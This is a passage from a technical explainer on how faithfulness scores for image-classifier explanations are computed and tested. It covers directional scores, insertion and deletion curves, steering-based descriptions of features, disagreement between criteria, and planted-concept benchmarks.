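3. Find the direction in feature space that raises s fastest: v = Wᵀ(t̂ − s â) / ‖A(h)‖. Scale it to length 1 to get v̂.
4. Measure how fast the class logit changes as the features move in that direction. This is the directional derivative, ∇z_c(h) · v̂, which the paper calls the directional score.
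5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all 130 phrases and show those with the highest scores.

With a linear head, the gradient of the logit is the class weight vector w_c, so the directional score is w_c · v̂. The score is positive if making the features more like the phrase would raise the logit.

For the tiger picture, suppose CLIP space is the same as our three-dimensional feature space and each phrase matches exactly one feature.

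| Phrase | Cosine with picture | Directional score for tiger |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.98 | −1.29 |
| Stripes | 0.20 | 1.96 |
| Mane | 0.10 | −1.04 |

Cosine ranks texture first, while the directional score correctly picks stripes. But texture's negative directional score is misleading, because its weight for tiger is slightly positive (0.1). The picture is already almost all texture, so the quickest way to make it more similar to "texture" is to remove the stripes and the mane. A negative score can mean that moving the picture in that direction removes other evidence for the class, rather than that the named feature counts against it. The effect should be weaker with real phrases, since their cosines with the original pictures are around 0.3.

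The directional score also doesn't test whether the feature is present. For a picture with no stripes, (10, 0, 1), "stripes" would score 2.00 for tiger, slightly more than for the picture of the tiger. The score measures how sensitive the logit is to a feature, but the feature's contribution to the decision also depends on its value. "Orange mottled plumage" could therefore score well on a photograph in which the plumage is hidden, especially because most candidate phrases come from the class name alone. Similarity can serve as a partial second check because it depends on what the picture shows.

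### Moving the features a finite distance

The directional score describes very small changes. The influence curve shows what happens over larger ones. It replaces the logit with a confidence between 0 and 1:

q(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(h)))

where m is the margin over the strongest rival class. For a step of length α, the evaluator computes

insertion = q(h + αv̂) − q(h)

deletion = q(h) − q(h − αv̂)

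The steps are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 per cent of the length of h, and the score is the sum over all six steps. A higher score is better in both tests, unlike in the usual deletion test, where lower is better. Both tests also add and subtract a direction instead of adding and removing ranked features as the earlier tests do.

In the tiger example, an 8 per cent step towards "stripes" raises the classifier's confidence by only 0.04, because it is already 0.95. An equal step away from "stripes" lowers it by 0.32. So deletion is the more sensitive of the two when the classifier is confident.

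The table gives the results for the top phrase on ResNet-50, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Method | Directional score | Share of negative scores | Insertion, summed | Deletion, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | −0.041 | 85.5% | −0.0002 | 0.0073 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.014 | 39.0% | −0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| TEXTER | 0.031 | 25.4% | 0.0122 | 0.0258 |
| FaithTrace | 0.060 | 3.6% | 0.0373 | 0.0550 |

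FaithTrace scores best on every measure, but the effects on confidence are small. Moving towards its best phrase raises the confidence by an average of 0.6 percentage points over the six steps, and moving away lowers it by an average of 0.9.

The sign of a directional or deletion score means little unless it is compared with the result for random phrases. The random phrases come from a list written for the predicted class, yet 85.5 per cent of them have negative directional scores. This may be the effect we saw with texture, where moving towards almost any phrase also moves the features away from what made the picture a good example of its class. Random phrases nevertheless have a positive deletion score, probably because a large step in any direction tends to help some rival class.

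### How much of FaithTrace's lead is built in?

FaithTrace chooses the phrase with the highest directional score, and the evaluation then measures that same score, so no method that chooses from the same list could beat it on any picture. Its average of 0.060 is therefore the highest the list allows, and for 3.6 per cent of pictures, every phrase on the list has a negative score.

The influence curve isn't an independent test either, because with a linear head, moving a distance α along v̂ changes the class logit by exactly α times the directional score. The curve does add a comparison with rival classes, which matters because a phrase could raise every logit equally.

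The results for the other two methods are more informative, since neither selects phrases by this score. On ResNet-50, Text-To-Concept's top phrase points in a direction that lowers the class logit in 39 per cent of pictures, compared with 25 per cent for TEXTER. But TEXTER does worse than Text-To-Concept on DINO ViT-S/8, a transformer pretrained without labels, where 62.5 per cent of its top phrases have negative scores, against 48.7 per cent for Text-To-Concept.

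All of these scores also depend on the learned map. If W represents orange badly, the direction for "orange mottled plumage" may represent something else, and the score would then measure the wrong property. This is a realistic concern for the brambling, because Moayeri and colleagues found colours to be the least reliable attributes. Fitting the map with squared error also doesn't prioritise the directions the head uses. Moayeri and colleagues suggest deriving the map from the classification head's weights instead, which might better preserve the classifier's behaviour, but they leave this to future work. A simpler precaution would be to fit several maps on different pictures and check that the same phrases score well with each.

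The FaithTrace paper includes two checks that don't rely on the scores. In one, Yamauchi and colleagues move the features a long way in a phrase's direction and generate a picture from the result. The picture for "vibrant blue plumage" shows blue, feather-like structures, and the one for "perched on rock" shows rock-like textures. This suggests that the map gave those phrases roughly the right meaning, though it doesn't show that the classifier relied on them in the original picture.

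The other check concerns a jay that the classifier mistook for a little blue heron. FaithTrace's phrase was "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of that heron do show wetlands. Text-To-Concept returned "bird in motion", which doesn't explain the error. The wetland explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the training data. Replacing the picture's background and running the classifier again would test it directly. Both checks are qualitative, so the paper has no independent measurement of how often FaithTrace is right.

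### Scoring descriptions of single features

Words can also label the individual units of an explanation. Scoring then tests whether the label fits what activates the unit, which is separate from whether the unit affects a class.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) describe SAE units in the image encoders of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3. The usual approach, which they call Top-k, is to show a language model the pictures that activate a unit most and ask what they have in common. Their alternative, steering, is to give the encoder a blank white picture, add the unit's direction to the activations at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. They also combine the two by steering while the model processes the top pictures.

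They score the descriptions in three ways:

- **Simulation.** A segmentation network marks the region that the description refers to. The score is the overlap between this region and the region where the unit is active, divided by their combined area.
- **CLIP similarity.** The score is the average cosine between the description and the active regions of the unit's top pictures.
- **Synthetic images.** An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the evaluator records how strongly they activate the unit. The AUROC is the probability that a generated picture activates it more than a random real one.

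As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with random directions of the same length and scored the resulting descriptions. The table shows averages over 1,000 units of Gemma 3's encoder.

| Source of description | Simulation overlap | CLIP similarity | Synthetic AUROC | Synthetic activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.691 | 0.353 |
| Top-k | 0.206 | 0.190 | 0.740 | 0.365 |
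| Both combined | 0.209 | 0.193 | 0.806 | 0.518 |
| Random direction | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.439 | 0.008 |

A description obtained from a random direction scores only 4 per cent lower than one obtained by steering on CLIP similarity, but 98 per cent lower on synthetic activation. So the synthetic-image scores clearly distinguish a real description from an irrelevant one, CLIP similarity hardly does, and simulation is in between. The random-direction control was needed because the largest language model described a bird in flight even when given a blank picture and no steering.

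Like "birdseed", Top-k descriptions may name something in the pictures other than what the unit detects. Steering described one unit as thin, intertwining branches, but Top-k described it as a "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 units for which the two methods' simulation scores differed most. For InternVL3, one version of Top-k described animals in 125 cases where steering described backgrounds. Because these units were selected for disagreement, the error is probably rarer across all units.

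An image generator asked for branches may add a bird, and the unit may respond to the bird. The AUROC uses only the order of the activations, so it can be perfect even if the differences between them are tiny. *CoSy* (2024), an earlier benchmark for descriptions of neurons, likewise compares activations on generated images with those on real control images. It reports both the AUROC and the difference in mean activation, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

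Other scores compare a unit's activations with labels that mark which pictures contain the described concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that cosine similarity fails at this when a constant is added to every activation. Suppose a unit's activations on four pictures are (1, 0, 0, 0) and only the first picture contains the concept, so the cosine is 1. Adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine to 0.76, although the unit separates the pictures just as well and its AUROC stays at 1.

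The circularity in FaithTrace's evaluation can also arise with CoSy. *LINE* (2026) generates pictures from candidate concepts while searching for a neuron's description, much as CoSy generates pictures to score one. A good CoSy score is therefore weaker evidence for LINE than for a method that never used generated pictures.

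## Do the scores agree, and how can a score be tested?

Scores often rank the same explanation methods differently. In the comparison of ICE, CRAFT and FACE, for example, reconstruction error ranked the methods in the opposite order from insertion and deletion. We need evidence about the scores themselves to decide which ranking to believe.

We usually check a measuring instrument by applying it to something whose true value we know, but explanations of trained networks have no known correct answer to compare against. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, because judging an explanation requires exact knowledge of the model's behaviour, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

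Researchers therefore test scores indirectly, in four ways:

- They damage an explanation on purpose and check that its score gets worse. Passing this test shows that the score detects that kind of damage.
- They plant features in a dataset or network, so that they know which ones matter, and check that explanations containing those features score best. This shows that the score works in an artificial setting.
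- They repeat the evaluation with other datasets, networks and settings. A stable ranking doesn't depend on arbitrary choices, but a biased score can be stable too.
- They compare the score with other scores. Agreement counts as evidence only if the scores are meant to measure the same thing and don't share a flaw.

### Why two sound scores can disagree

Researchers already knew of the disagreement from work on heatmaps. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychological measurement to heatmap scores and found that the scores didn't measure a single notion of faithfulness. In 2022, Gevaert and colleagues compared a larger selection of scores and confirmed this.

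One might conclude that most of the scores are inaccurate. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues instead that they test different claims, and gives an example in which several definitions rank the same explanations differently. A classifier's score depends on four features that can be on or off:

| Features switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
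| 2 and 3 | 7 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations differently without any measurement error. Suppose explanation P names features 2 and 3, and explanation Q names features 3 and 4. If we keep only the named features, the classifier's score falls by 13 for P and 14 for Q, so P is better on sufficiency. If we remove the named features, the classifier's score falls by 15 for P and 19 for Q, so Q is better on comprehensiveness.

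A third criterion, infidelity, compares the importance of each feature with the change in the score when that feature is removed. In this example, removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. An explanation with those importances has an infidelity of zero, the best possible value. But its top two features, 1 and 2, do worse than P and Q on both of the other criteria. Removing feature 1 lowers the score a lot when the other three features are present, but very little when only feature 2 is present.

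The paper covers only input attributions, which assign importance to pixels, words or other inputs. The example also applies to internal features, since it needs only four features and a function that combines them. Re-insertion at an earlier layer could produce the same numbers.

With a linear head, the two tests can't conflict as long as both measure the same single logit and use the same baseline. Let T be the total contribution of all features and C the contribution of the named ones. Keeping only the named features lowers the logit by T − C, and removing them lowers it by C. The explanation with the largest C therefore does best on both tests.

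The conflict can return if we measure probabilities and there are several classes. Suppose tiger's margin over both lion and leopard is 6 with all the features and 0 with none. Set A adds 3 to both margins, while set B adds 6 to the margin over lion and nothing to the margin over leopard. Keeping only A gives tiger a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.50 for B, so A is better on sufficiency. Removing A lowers the probability only to 0.91, while removing B lowers it to 0.50, so B is better on comprehensiveness. The scores disagree because a set is sufficient only if it puts tiger ahead of every other class, while removing it changes the prediction if even one other class then overtakes tiger.

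*Navigating Disagreement* concludes that the choice of criterion should depend on what the explanation is for. Its case study is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit, stating the principal reasons. The paper shows that a selection procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo amounts to a particular faithfulness score, and that the rules and purposes of these notices justify some of the choices behind that score but not others. For an image classifier, comprehensiveness is more useful than sufficiency to someone who wants to know which features to edit to change a decision. Low agreement between the two scores is not a reason to distrust either one.

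### Orderings known in advance

The randomisation test that Kumar and Ahuja used for SURF relies on a known ordering. It is worth running because other measures failed it, but a random explanation is easy to beat, and a score that detects one may still be unable to rank two reasonable methods. A finer test would change the explanation less, for example by swapping two importances or replacing one concept out of five.

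Cai and colleagues instead used theory to predict how three heatmap methods would rank. Vanilla Gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the sensitivities along a path from a baseline image to the original. They expected Integrated Gradients to be best and Vanilla Gradient worst.

They first tested ROAR, the remove-and-retrain method. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, all three methods scored worse than random removal on three image datasets. Integrated Gradients ranked first on one dataset and last on another. When they instead kept the most important pixels and retrained, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

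They trace ROAR's results partly to features with negative importance. The tiger example shows how this can happen with internal features. ROAR removes stripes and texture from the tiger picture first, because mane counts against tiger. It removes mane and texture from the lion picture first, because stripes count against lion. This leaves only the mane feature in tiger pictures and only the stripes feature in lion pictures. A retrained head can learn that mane means tiger and classify every picture correctly. ROAR would therefore give the explanation a bad score, even though the explanation ranked the features correctly.

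Keeping the top features avoids this underestimate but can cause an overestimate, because the choice of features may again reveal the class. An explanation that wrongly kept manes for tigers and stripes for lions would score as well as the correct one. Checking that three heatmap methods rank in the expected order doesn't test for this error.

The ordering also failed in a larger experiment on ImageNet. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the classification head and measured the gap in accuracy between keeping relevant pixels and removing them. On ResNet50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and SmoothGrad 9.6. On SwinT, a transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3 and SmoothGrad 14.4. Cai and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients itself fails on SwinT, perhaps because the effects of interacting features cancel out along its path. They may be right, but when scores don't match an ordering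 based on theory, we can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the score or the theory is wrong.

### Data with planted concepts

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) used planted concepts to test internal features. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model keeps a trained encoder frozen, learns a direction in the encoder's feature space for each named concept, and trains a new head to predict the class from the concept scores. Developers usually judge such models by their classification accuracy.

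The study used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The true concepts determine the class, so the researchers could replace the trained head with a fixed rule that maps concepts to classes. If each concept score measures the concept it is named after, the fixed rule should work as well as the trained head.

| How the model learned the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
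|---|---|---|---|
| Task pictures, correct labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very different pictures, correct labels | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task pictures, labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

All six models have almost perfect accuracy with a trained head, but their accuracy ranges from 0.04 to 1.00 with the fixed rule. Guessing would give about 0.03. Classification accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the concepts are right.

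A trained head can succeed with meaningless concepts because it can recover the original features from the concept scores. In the tiger example, scores along three random directions give three linear equations in texture, stripes and mane. A head can solve these equations and then apply the original weights. More generally, if the features vary in only m dimensions, m random concepts are enough. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that accuracy with random concepts approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck as the number of concepts grew. Models with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with equally many random ones.

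They propose two kinds of metric that don't depend on classification accuracy. The first applies when the concepts come from a different set of pictures. A simple classifier tries to tell that set's features from those of the task pictures, and its error rate ε gives the divergence

d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The divergence is 0 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 2 if the classifier never makes a mistake. On Elements, it correlated above 0.9 with the actual error of the concepts on the new pictures. An evaluator can compute it without concept labels for the task, but the evidence for it comes from only four related sets of synthetic pictures.

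The second metric applies when another network supplies the labels. It measures the size of the label errors and their correlation with the encoder's features. Random errors tend to average out in training, which is why the model with 25 per cent noise did so well, but systematic errors, such as labelling every picture of water "boat", don't. Computing this metric requires some true labels.

The correlation separates systematic errors from random ones, but it ranks the three labelling networks badly. Grounding DINO has the lowest average correlation, at 0.142, followed by CLIP at 0.152 and DINOv3 at 0.155. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion, but the fixed rule ranks the three in the opposite order. The correlations are close together, and the model with Grounding DINO's labels used a different training method, so the reversal may not hold in general.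 Still, the correlation shouldn't be used alone to choose a labelling network.

The measures can disagree even when the concepts are known. Grounding DINO's labels gave the highest concept accuracy of the three but the lowest accuracy with the fixed rule. One likely reason is that each picture shows only a few of the possible concepts. A model can miss most of the concepts in a picture and still have high concept accuracy because it is right about the many that are absent, but the fixed rule depends on the ones that are present.

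In this study, a concept score is "faithful" if it matches the concept's name, so a concept can pass the test even if the original classifier never used it. The synthetic data on which SAEs recovered few of the true features had known features but no names or classes. A more complete benchmark for feature-level explanations would need known concepts and a classifier known to use them.

### Does the ranking survive a change of setting?

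Gevaert and colleagues also found that results on one image dataset don't necessarily hold on another. Such differences are hard to interpret because a new dataset or network changes the explanations as well as the score, and a method may really be better on one network than on another.

The score is easier to isolate when the pictures, the network and the explanations stay fixed and only the evaluator's way of removing features changes. Any change in the ranking must then come from the score. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) tried three replacements for removed pixels on the ConvNeXt network. Their score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. RISE is a heatmap method based on random masks, and Ra-NEM is their own method.

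| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |

The ranking is the same each time, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE is 0.20 with zero and only 0.06 with blur.

### Training a method to maximise the score

Ra-NEM needs a further check because its training maximises this kind of score directly. It is a network that looks at a frozen classifier's internal activations and gives every pixel an importance. During training, it works as follows:

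1. Choose a random number k.
2. Keep the k most important pixels and replace the others with zeros, a blurred copy or noise.
3. Run the frozen classifier on the result.
4. Adjust Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

Averaging over random values of k approximates the area under the insertion curve. Hard top-k selection has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation.

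On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Ra-NEM had the best average score over four networks, at 0.494. The next best method averaged 0.455, but over only the three convolutional networks. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks and fifth on VGG16. These results show that the training worked on new pictures, but not whether the rankings reflect the classifier's reasoning. The same question arose for FaithTrace, which selects phrases by the score used to evaluate them. Cai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and Wang in which optimising such a score produced sequences of removals that changed the prediction as much as possible but did not reflect how the model normally behaves.

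Møller and colleagues ran three further checks:

- They randomised the classifier's weights and found almost no correlation (0.051) between the old and new heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore depend on the classifier.
- They added small amounts of noise to the pictures. Ra-NEM's heatmaps changed less than those of any other method.
- They measured how much of a picture they had to remove to change the prediction. On ResNet50 it was 17 per cent with Ra-NEM and 24 per cent with RISE.

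The first two tests are independent of the training objective, but neither measures whether the ranking is right. A method would pass both if it drew a new arbitrary ranking for each set of weights and gave that ranking to every picture. The third tests the ranking, but it closely resembles the deletion curve and, like the training, replaces pixels with zeros. The stable ranking in the table isn't independent evidence either, because Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements. A stronger test would use a replacement that wasn't used in training, such as content from an image generator.

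The same problem can arise with internal features. It is mild with a linear head, because the best insertion order for a logit follows the features' true contributions. But at earlier layers, an optimiser could find sets of features that combine into an unusual vector with a high class score.

A single ranking may also fail to give the best set of every size. Suppose features A and B raise the score by 5 together but not at all separately, while C raises it by 3. The best single feature is C, and the best pair is A and B. Maximising the area under the curve produces a compromise between the two, so the first three or five features in the highest-scoring order may not be the best set of that size.

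### A test that doesn't use the concept names

Insertion and deletion can also give a good score to the wrong part of an explanation. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built a classifier that cuts a picture into regions, scores each region on named concepts, and combines the regions using learned attention weights. Leaving aside the bias and an optional correction for region size, the contribution of region i to a class is

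attention weight α_i × (class weights w · concept scores z_i)

The researchers ranked the regions by this contribution, then removed or inserted them by changing their feature vectors. As a control, they ranked the regions by attention alone, ignoring the concepts. The table gives the results for 3,000 bird pictures from CUB.

| Ranking of regions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Prediction kept with top region only |
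|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × concept evidence | 0.444 | 0.670 | 90.5% |
| Attention alone | 0.445 | 0.670 | 90.5% |
| Random, matched for area | 0.497 | 0.647 | 83.3% |
| Random | 0.555 | 0.620 | 68.2% |

The concept evidence makes almost no difference to these scores. They show that the model selects regions that matter to its prediction, although region size can explain about half of the advantage over a random order. They don't show that the concepts are right, because shuffling the concept names, so that "red beak" became "striped wing", would leave every number in the table unchanged.

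The model is its own explanation, so this doesn't test a frozen classifier. But the point about names also applies to re-insertion, since the head receives only numbers, not concept names.

Eisenberg and colleagues therefore tested the names separately. They matched 279 of the model's 369 concepts to bird attributes that people had labelled in CUB, then checked whether the attributes present in each picture ranked near the top. Mean average precision, which is higher when correct attributes rank nearer the top, was 18.4 per cent for the full contribution score, 17.1 per cent for a control that attached names using attention, and 11.2 per cent for random attributes. The concept evidence thus improved the overall ranking, but among the first five attributes, which a reader would see first, the attention control was right more often, 29.9 per cent of the time against 26.3 per cent.
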